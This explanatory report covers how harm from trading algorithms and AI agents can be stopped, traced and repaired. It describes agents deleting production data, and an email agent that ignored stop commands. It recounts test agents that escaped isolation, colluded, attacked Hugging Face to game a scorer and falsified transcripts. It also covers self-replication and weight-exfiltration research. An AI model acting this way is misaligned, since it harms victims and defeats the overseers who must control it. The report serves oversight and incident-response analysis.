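Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. In the United States, during most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it again. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Separate rules set a moving price band for each share and pause trading in that share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The main advantage of these circuit breakers over the market access rule is that they do not depend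 on firms having good controls.

However, circuit breakers respond to prices, so they may not trigger when a firm is ruining itself without moving the market much. In 37 of Knight's 154 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. In about half of the 154, either Knight's share of trading or the price move was smaller. A halt can also make things worse if investors expect it. China suspended its market-wide circuit breaker within a week of introducing it in January 2016, after it had twice ended trading early and critics had said it encouraged people to sell before the next halt.

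### When an exchange will cancel a trade

Some trades happen too fast to stop, but an exchange has the authority to cancel them afterwards. After the flash crash, US exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those just before the plunge. They chose that threshold after the event, so a trader who bought at 65% below the earlier price could not have known that the trade would be cancelled. CME Group called for uniform standards that traders would know in advance.

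By August 2012 the exchanges had standards for cancelling erroneous trades. When an error affected 20 or more stocks, they would generally cancel a trade only if its price was at least 30% away from a reference price. For an error in a single stock, the threshold was 10% or less. Under this rule, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. The rule made a widespread error harder to reverse than an isolated one, even though the widespread error did more damage.

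Exchanges are this strict because cancelling a trade takes something away from the other party, who may already have resold the shares or made further trades that depend on them. If an exchange cancelled every trade that somebody regretted, nobody could rely on a completed one. Exchanges therefore judge a trade by how abnormal its price was, regardless of whether the order came from a person, a faulty router or an AI agent. If an agent buys the wrong shares at a normal price, its owner can probably sell them, at some cost, but no exchange will cancel the trade.

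Public blockchains normally have no operator who can cancel a transaction. Once the network has settled a transfer, the sender can recover the money only if the recipient agrees to send it back. But the issuers of some digital currencies can freeze tokens, and in 2016 most users of the Ethereum network adopted a changed version of its ledger to recover money that an attacker had drained from an investment fund called The DAO. The recovery took weeks of public argument and split the network in two, so someone whose agent has made a bad trade can't expect the same remedy.

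### What changes when AI agents trade

Central bankers expect AI agents to take on more of this work. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden foresees agents that devise and execute trading strategies and make payments for consumers. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK finance, published a survey of financial firms that October. Among firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, so they don't show how much money the agents can move.

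The official assessments treat a market disruption caused by agents as a future risk. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying* reports that in April 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded that the financial system had not adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. In November the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. An automatically generated entry in an incident monitor, OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), likewise describes harm that could plausibly happen. None of these sources documents a case of an agent based on a language model disrupting a market, though they do not prove that no such agent has ever contributed to a disruption. Business Quarter reports that institutions will still need to establish which system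 initiated a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

The reported losses so far are mostly personal. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a software engineer, Jake Nesler, whose agent made one good decision and a string of losing trades in its first week, using $100,000 of simulated money. After he adjusted it, the agent returned about 7% in 30 days, compared with roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500. One account over one month is very little evidence of whether such agents are profitable, and no evidence of what would happen if thousands traded at once.

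The Bank worries more about that second question. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* quotes Breeden's warning that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. They might well do so, because many run on the same few models. Nesler's agent kept choosing large, well-known companies until he overrode it. The newspaper attributes these choices to the conventional financial advice in the models' training data. If agents share such tendencies, a fall in prices could lead many of them to sell at the same time. But owners like Nesler also steer their agents differently, which might make the agents less alike. The Financial Policy Committee adds that such harm could arise even if every agent does what its owner intended.

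Trading agents might also coordinate deliberately. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, sees a risk of collusion between them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

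Controls at individual firms would catch little of this. Rule 15c3-5 would stop an agent that malfunctioned as SMARS did, but a thousand agents could each stay within their limits and still sell at the same moment. A market-wide pause is better suited to that because it doesn't depend on identifying an agent at fault. Breeden said the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic. The Knight case supports her view, since SMARS made about 1,500 trades a second, too fast for a person to approve each one.

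A kill switch aimed only at AI agents could backfire, though. If agents were a large share of the buyers, switching them off would remove buyers just when the market needed them. The 2010 pause instead stopped trading for everyone and then let the same participants return. To judge which design was safer, regulators would need to know how much of the market's buying came from agents before a crisis, because they would not have time to find out during one.

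Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, would start with testing rather than formal regulation, though he thinks regulation may follow, according to The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026). TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* quotes his warning about automated trading, that agents can "learn to cheat and learn to lie". In an article published on 30 September 2026, he called for rigorous testing of models before and after deployment, and for "credible points of intervention". Popowicz's (2026) headline, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, emphasises the means of stopping a model.

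Testing one model at a time would not reveal how large numbers of agents behave together. The Bank is studying this in Project Logos with the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. The project places AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers. Simulations could show which kinds of agent tend to sell together, and how long a pause would have to be for buyers to return. But their results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones people use.

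Many of those may come from outside the banks. The CNA commentary is by a hydrologist who had never traded before. In six days, he used an AI coding agent to build a system that trades on prediction markets around the clock without supervision. He argues that regulators have identified the risk correctly but are wrong to concentrate on institutions. He also cites an estimate that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets on Polymarket, a prediction market that settles its trades on a blockchain. The estimate comes from an analytics company and reached him second-hand, so it is uncertain.

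His argument is stronger for some markets than for others. A home-built agent that trades US shares has to go through a broker, which must apply limits to each customer's orders, and an exchange may cancel the agent's most extreme erroneous trades. If the same agent trades on a blockchain, there may be no broker to block an order and no exchange to cancel a trade, leaving only whatever spending limit its owner has set.

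## Can deleted data and cyberattacks by agents be caught in time?

A trader whose software buys the wrong shares can usually resell them at some price, but a company whose agent deletes its database needs a copy that the agent couldn't reach. Such a copy existed in two of the best-known deletions, although both owners at first had reason to think it didn't. Cyberattacks are harder to repair because a backup can restore data that an agent has destroyed but can't undo the copying of data.

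### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 it was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the job as a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system where developers try out changes.

The agent had a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found a token (a string of characters that works as a password for programs) on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a single request. That request deleted the volume holding the production database (the live one that customers depended on) and apparently the backups stored with it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said this took nine seconds.

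Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, says that PocketOS created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete production data. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main point. The token had account-wide access, the broadest of Railway's four levels, and the process for creating one didn't make the narrower options obvious.

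Nobody could have stopped the deletion once the agent had sent the request. Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions made through its website, which gave customers time to cancel. It carried out deletions made through its API, the interface for programs, immediately, though it has since added the delay there too. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any request from the customer's own scripts. Earlier, the agent had been working on a test system and had no obvious reason to use a token that reached the live one, but only someone watching the session on PocketOS's side could have seen that warning sign.

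The deletion was easy to attribute because PocketOS knew which agent it had been running, and Crane published a long account of the deletion the next day. Like the bank in the forged-invoice example, Railway alone would have had more trouble, because nothing in the request showed what had prompted it.

Press reports disagree about how much data PocketOS lost. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data. That was a fair reading of what Crane could see at the time, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. However, Railway kept "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane says Railway's chief executive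 had just told him the data was recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data".

The claim that all the data was recovered comes from Railway, which has an interest in saying so, but Crane's post also suggests it. PocketOS most likely got back everything, or nearly everything, about three days after the deletion, and the reports of permanent loss probably describe the position before then. Its customers still had an outage, and the recovery depended on Railway's staff and on backups that Railway kept for a different kind of emergency.

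### Replit and OpenClaw

The Replit deletion of July 2025 was similar. Jason Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes and learned of the deletion only afterwards, so nobody had a chance to stop it. He knew at once which agent was responsible, and the deletion was reversed using saved checkpoints.

Both owners had reason to think for a while that the loss was permanent, Lemkin because of the agent's false statement and Crane because, according to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the interface. An owner who believes this may start rebuilding the data by hand or overwrite the storage that still holds it.

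In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had OpenClaw working on her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat messages. By her account, she had told it to check with her before acting, but it began deleting messages anyway. She saw the deletions on her phone as they happened and told it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

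Yue detected the problem and decided what to do about it almost immediately. The delay came from carrying out the stop. From her phone, she could only send the agent another message, which it could ignore as it had ignored the first instruction. A stop control has to work on the program that runs the agent, and the one Yue had was in another room.

| | Stopping | Attribution | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
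| **Replit, July 2025** | Failed. The owner learned of the deletion afterwards. | Immediate | Worked, although the agent had said it was impossible |
| **OpenClaw, February 2026** | Failed from the phone, then worked at the computer | Immediate | Depends on whether the agent erased the messages or only moved them to the bin |
| **PocketOS, April 2026** | Failed. One request did all the damage. | Immediate | Worked after about three days, from backups the owner didn't control |

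Attribution was easy in all three cases because the owners had started the agents themselves, but it did not help recover the data. The owners needed copies of the data, and even a full log of every command would not have replaced those.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An agent is much harder to trace to its operator when it harms someone who has never heard of it. In July 2026 a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, didn't realise the agents were its own until a week after the attack ended.

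OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to keep the agents off the internet. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever answered correctly. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

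OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it.

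The main events, in UTC, were:

- **27 June.** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July.** After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. It took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
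- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11 July.** At 4:38 a.m. the agents obtained internal information from a Hugging Face server, including credentials. At 4:07 p.m. they ran their first command on one of its servers.
- **12 July.** Within 13 hours of that command, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.
- **13 July.** Shortly before 1 a.m. they copied private source code. Hugging Face cut off their access later that day.
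- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced the breach, without knowing which model was behind it.
- **19 July.** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate agents that were breaking into its own systems.
- **20 July.** OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and told the company.
- **21 July.** OpenAI (2026) disclosed this publicly.

Hugging Face's own timeline starts a little earlier, probably because it counts the agents' preparations as part of the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists the first action at 2:28 a.m. on 9 July and the last at 2:14 p.m. on 13 July.

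### Whether anyone could have stopped it

Nobody can review a deletion request in the moment before it takes effect, but OpenAI had weeks to stop these agents. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before they got into Hugging Face. As early as 26 May, an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board. As with Knight Capital's 97 emails, somebody had the information, but the people who could have stopped the system either didn't see it or didn't think it was serious.

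Once the attack began, there was much less time to catch it. On 11 July, agents shared the first stolen Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after obtaining them. About 11 hours later, they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models produce before they act. It says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If OpenAI had first noticed the attack when the credentials leaked, a response that took an hour would have been too slow to stop the agents from sharing them, but it would have left more than ten hours to prevent the takeover of the servers. A page the day before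 could have prevented both the sharing of the credentials and the takeover.

It is hard to know how far to trust this claim, because OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with hindsight and does not say how often the same monitor would have raised false alarms among tens of thousands of agents. Nobody outside the company has checked the claim. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the METR and Redwood researchers to look only at the days around the attack. The effectiveness of its safeguards was outside their remit. Detection was only part of the problem. On 27 June the alert reached the right staff, who correctly linked it to ExploitGym but let the run continue. The new rule about pausing after 30 minutes may therefore matter more than the better monitor, if staff follow it.

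Stopping the agents also took time after OpenAI decided something was wrong. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 p.m. and responders began stopping the runs at 5:37 p.m., more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI is now building tools that would let responders halt a whole category of tests at once.

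Hugging Face could not see any of the earlier warning signs inside OpenAI. About 46 hours passed between the first command on its servers and the last recorded action. The attack took place mostly over a weekend, and Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It is unclear how much more damage the agents would have done if Hugging Face had been slower. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified, but don't know why.

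### Why attribution took nine days

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analysed with its own AI agents. The company says this took hours instead of days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first slowed the work by blocking requests that contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

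Even so, the log showed what the attacking agents did but not who ran them. The agents had used other people's credentials and worked partly through other companies' services. OpenAI had records of what its agents were doing but did not know that some of those records were of a break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after the announcement, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected.

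OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection almost by accident. While investigating the break-in to its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also seen the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had half of the evidence, and they identified the agents the day they compared it.

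Agent identifiers and identity binding probably wouldn't have sped this up much. An agent that breaks out of its test environment is unlikely to attach its deployer's label to what it does next. Identity binding could even have misled the investigators, because the agents used accounts bound to people who had merely leaked their passwords. Regular evidence sharing between companies would have helped more, especially if developers routinely searched their own agents' records after such a breach became public.

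OpenAI did not yet know what its agents had done between 8 and 13 July, so it had not cleaned up after them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the same service.

### The Medicare portal

An earlier incident took much longer to discover. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

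| Interval | Delay |
|---|---|
| First command on a Hugging Face server to the last recorded action | 46 hours |
| Start of the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's attribution | 9 days |
| Hugging Face's announcement to OpenAI's attribution | 4 days |
| Medicare access to OpenAI's discovery | 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI's discovery to its report to the government | 10 to 40 days |
| Medicare access to the report | 84 days |

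The durations are ranges because OpenAI could have learned of the access at any point in August. At least six weeks passed before the company knew what its agent had done, and at least ten more days before it told the government. An operator that deleted its records after 72 hours, as Google's "no-logging" service did, would probably never have learned of the access from them. Keeping logs for longer made attribution possible in this case, but by then it was too late to stop the access.

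The two attacks also differ in who noticed first. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and could start replacing credentials and rebuilding servers a week before it knew who was responsible. A victim that hasn't noticed an attack depends on the deployer to tell it, so repairs can't start until the attack has been attributed. The ten days or more between OpenAI's discovery and its report therefore matter more than the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's attribution.

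### What the records achieved

The records helped OpenAI contain the damage after 20 July. Its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym altogether, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack. Without the records, OpenAI would have struggled to know what to remove or which model to withdraw.

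The transcripts also helped explain why the agents acted as they did, because they included the agents' reasoning. From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were looking for clues about the scoring program, and that many of them recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. Many of these agents were trying to pass tests that they could not pass honestly. OpenAI should therefore look beyond better passwords, which would not reduce the pressure to cheat, and remove the impossible tasks, which should.

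To read the records, though, the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI models go through roughly 1,300 long transcripts. They describe those models as often unreliable. No team could complete such a review in the 26 minutes between the first theft of credentials and their spread to other agents.

The investigators also could not fully trust the transcripts. Some agents tried to falsify them because they expected the scoring program to check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different kinds of falsification. The cases the investigators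 found were small tests aimed at the scoring program, not at people, and the same transcripts showed the agents preparing them. But the investigators acknowledge that more skilful falsification would be harder to find, so the true number could be higher.

It is less clear whether the records have made OpenAI accountable in Bovens's sense. The investigators could question the company's staff and publish their conclusions, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, and the investigators had no power to impose a penalty. They write that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their findings. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why the authorities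 haven't charged OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program whose author released it as an experiment in 1988 and was criminally convicted after it spread across the early internet.

### Restored service and disclosed data

Hugging Face could reverse much of the damage to its systems. It fixed the weaknesses that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. If the agents had altered those, the harm could have spread to other companies before anyone noticed.

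The disclosure could not be reversed. The agents downloaded four private collections of source code and read data from private datasets. Schneier quotes Hugging Face's later statement that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. Replacing a password prevents anyone from using it again but does not take back what someone has already read with it. Likewise, if agents have seen the solutions to a test, a high score may no longer show that a model can solve the problems.

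Attribution did reduce this harm somewhat. Once Hugging Face knew that OpenAI was responsible, it was dealing with a company that had reason to cooperate, for example by securing or deleting its copies. A criminal group would not have helped. But the agents had also put some of the private data, partly encrypted, in public storage, so OpenAI could not guarantee that nobody else had a copy.

The disclosure was limited mainly by what the agents were looking for. Wijk and colleagues think activity against Hugging Face fell partly because the agents had found little that would help them fool the scoring program. Agents looking for customers' private data, with the same administrator-level access to several groups of servers, might have taken far more in the same 46 hours.

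The harm from the Medicare access similarly depends on what the agent saw. If it opened no personal records, the government could repair most of the damage by closing the route it used. If it read medical or financial details, nothing done later could make them private again, but a prompt warning would have let the people affected watch for fraud. A delay of 84 days would have taken away much of that chance.

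## Can an agent that copies itself still be traced and stopped?

OpenAI was slow to find the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it could stop them by withdrawing the model they ran on. Withdrawing the model would not stop an agent that had self-replicated, meaning that it had set up working copies of itself on computers its deployer does not control. A full copy includes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its output), the software to run them, and the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools.

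Agents often start other agents during ordinary work. If the invoice agent has 500 emails to read, it might start five sub-agents and give each 100. All of them run through the deployer's account, so the deployer can log what they do and switch them off together.

Some cases fall in between. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent manages a service while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down. An agent that ignored its quota and filled the servers with copies would break a rule, but the company would still control the servers. An agent might also copy only its harness to an outside computer and keep using the original model over the internet. The company hosting the model could still see and refuse its requests.

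### What the deployer loses

Logs and real-time monitoring depend on an agent's inputs and outputs passing through the deployer's systems. Those of a copy running its own weights on a server outside the deployer's control do not. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a similar problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Whoever runs the model can disable any extra monitoring, and the developer can't patch weaknesses because it no longer hosts the weights. The institute was writing about people who misuse these models, but the reasoning also applies to copies an agent makes.

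A deployer can shut down only the copies on machines it controls. As Euronews (2026) reports, shutting down one infected computer isn't enough if working copies exist elsewhere. The owners of those other computers could wipe them, but may not know the copies are there. The deployer may not know either, and has no right to break into other people's computers to look.

Investigators who trace a copy to the company that launched the original can question the company, fine it and make it compensate the victims, but the company still can't switch the copy off. A company can usually stop an agent that it hosts itself, but a self-replicating agent can put copies on machines the company doesn't control.

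*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure, would require deployers to register every copy and sub-agent as soon as it is created. Deployers would set their replication policy in advance, because agents can replicate too fast for anyone to decide each case. An unregistered copy "stands outside every legal loop", but the rules could still make the responsible company liable for it and require registered agents to report any unregistered agent they encounter.

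The reports might help locate copies. But an agent that breaks into a server is unlikely to register its copies or label its actions with an identifier. Liability also does little if the deployer is a criminal who downloaded an open-weight model anonymously.

### How delay multiplies the copies

If the number of copies doubles at a fixed interval, the number after a delay is:

copies = starting copies × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

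If an agent starts as one copy and the number of copies doubles every day, there are 1,024 copies after ten days. The eleventh day adds another 1,024, for a total of 2,048.

A fast response therefore matters more here than it did for the runaway payments, where halving the response time halved the loss. Responding after five days instead of ten leaves 32 copies to remove instead of 1,024.

Responders have to find nearly every copy, including those on computers whose owners have noticed nothing, because any that remain can keep multiplying. If responders remove 99% of the 1,024 copies, about ten remain, and there will be more than 1,000 again within a week unless somebody has fixed the weakness that let them spread.

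Growth can't continue at this rate forever, because the supply of vulnerable computers runs out. But that may happen before anyone responds.

### Ten minutes of Slammer

In January 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many owners had not installed it. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured the worm's growth from the traffic it sent to monitored parts of the internet. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all.

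A worm that starts on one machine and doubles every 8.5 seconds would reach 75,000 machines in just over 16 doublings, or about two minutes and 20 seconds. Slammer took longer because it clogged the networks it was using and increasingly hit machines it had already infected.

Network operators responded quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour. They were lucky that the traffic was easy to recognise and that blocking it disrupted little else. Their filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Slammer carried no destructive code, but the congestion alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

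Finding the infected machines was also hard, because an error in how the worm chose addresses meant that observers in any one part of the internet would never receive traffic from many of them. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore and colleagues warn that a worm that spread for ten minutes and then stopped transmitting could have left many infected machines that nobody would ever identify. They conclude that defences against such worms have to be automatic, and note that worms of this kind had so far deterred attribution and prosecution.

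### Why an agent spreads more slowly than a worm

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and fit in a single network packet. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model that researchers have used in replication tests, has weights of about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much data. The model also needs a server with powerful graphics processors, which costs $5 to $8 an hour to rent. An agent would have to earn or steal that money, or break into a suitable machine.

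These needs can help defenders notice an agent copying itself. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new computer would be conspicuous. His argument is a good one where somebody monitors the network.

Slower growth can still be too fast to contain. The number of machines infected by Code Red, an earlier worm, doubled about every 37 minutes, and the worm infected more than 359,000 machines on a single day in July 2001.

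An agent could release a small worm instead of copying itself. SecurityWeek reports an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents, initially unaware of one another, worked on the same software with conflicting instructions. They concluded that the others were obstructing them and deployed self-replicating malware against each other. Such malware doesn't have to contain a model, so the size of the agent's weights doesn't limit how fast the malware can spread.

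### Tests of the separate skills

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) breaks self-replication into four capabilities:

- **Obtaining weights:** getting a copy of the model out of a controlled environment.
- **Obtaining resources:** acquiring money or computing power.
- **Replicating onto compute:** installing a working copy on new machines.
- **Persistence:** keeping access to those machines and avoiding a return to human control.

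The benchmark has 20 groups of tasks. The institute gives the total number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. The tasks run in a closed environment, mostly with simulated versions of outside services. In one, the agent has to create a copy of itself that can create another.

The institute tested seven models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine when given only the hardest versions. The score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works, which may be too generous because a failed attempt outside a test could alert somebody. Every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use. The models also struggled to get past realistic protections around weights and to build copies that would keep running.

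Models have improved rapidly since 2023. In the December 2025 report, the institute compared models on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running.

An agent has to complete every stage to replicate, so a 60% average can mean a much lower chance of success. With an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

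### A chain of three copies

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that current systems could not yet combine such skills over long periods in real environments. Three months later, researchers at the AI safety group Palisade Research demonstrated the whole sequence under easier conditions. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026), they instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there.

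Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse (16 of 48). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of such runs, up from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. But Claude could not access its own weights and installed a Qwen model instead, so the 81% measures how well Claude can set up another model and doesn't show that it can copy itself.

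The researchers then gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a rented machine in Canada and left it alone. Over two hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The researchers could easily stop the chain because they had rented all four machines. Anyone else trying to stop it would have needed cooperation from three cloud companies with machines in four countries.

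Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If OpenAI's staff took the full hour allowed by the company's new response targets, the first copy would probably already be running elsewhere.

Air and colleagues note that large transfers and heavy processor use are visible in principle but routine at companies that work with AI. They also cite a 2024 estimate that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

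Palisade built a simulator to extrapolate from its results. At Opus's success rate, it produced 13,000 simulated copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. That implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as an upper limit because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Reaching that rate would also require the copies to be as skilled as Opus, but the copies in the experiment were Qwen models.

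Real targets would be much harder to attack. Each test server had one simple planted weakness, no layers of defence, and login details stored where a real web application would rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors is probably the main obstacle outside a test.

The number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before someone removes it. In a separate series of tests, excluding refusals, the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. At those rates, an agent needs about 5 to 17 attempts per copy, and each failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice it.

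### Household devices

A study Anthropic published on 12 October 2026 is relevant to the shortage of suitable servers because it examined whether small models could spread through poorly secured household devices. Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* reports that the researchers ran one model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, and that another small model set up AI processing on eight of nine types of hardware.

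The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that small models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, could do many of the steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests. Those models needed separate computing infrastructure, so the tests did not show that a capable agent can run entirely on household devices. The researchers wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Anthropic thinks small models could complete the sequence by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, but calls this a rough projection.

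According to CoinGape's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models May Soon Be Capable of Self-Replication*, the first self-copying agents would probably take days to double in number. If they doubled every three days, one copy would become about ten in ten days, which a competent security team could handle. But hardly anyone monitors a television box for unusual traffic, so copies there could go unnoticed for much longer. After 60 days, the same growth would produce about a million copies if enough vulnerable devices were within reach.

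### What has happened outside tests

None of these studies or reports describes a case of an AI agent copying its own model onto outsiders' computers. O'Reilly said in May that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with a language model. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that Palisade's models replicated because the researchers told them to.

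Some evidence suggests that models will try to copy themselves under particular conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The researchers set up that situation deliberately, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

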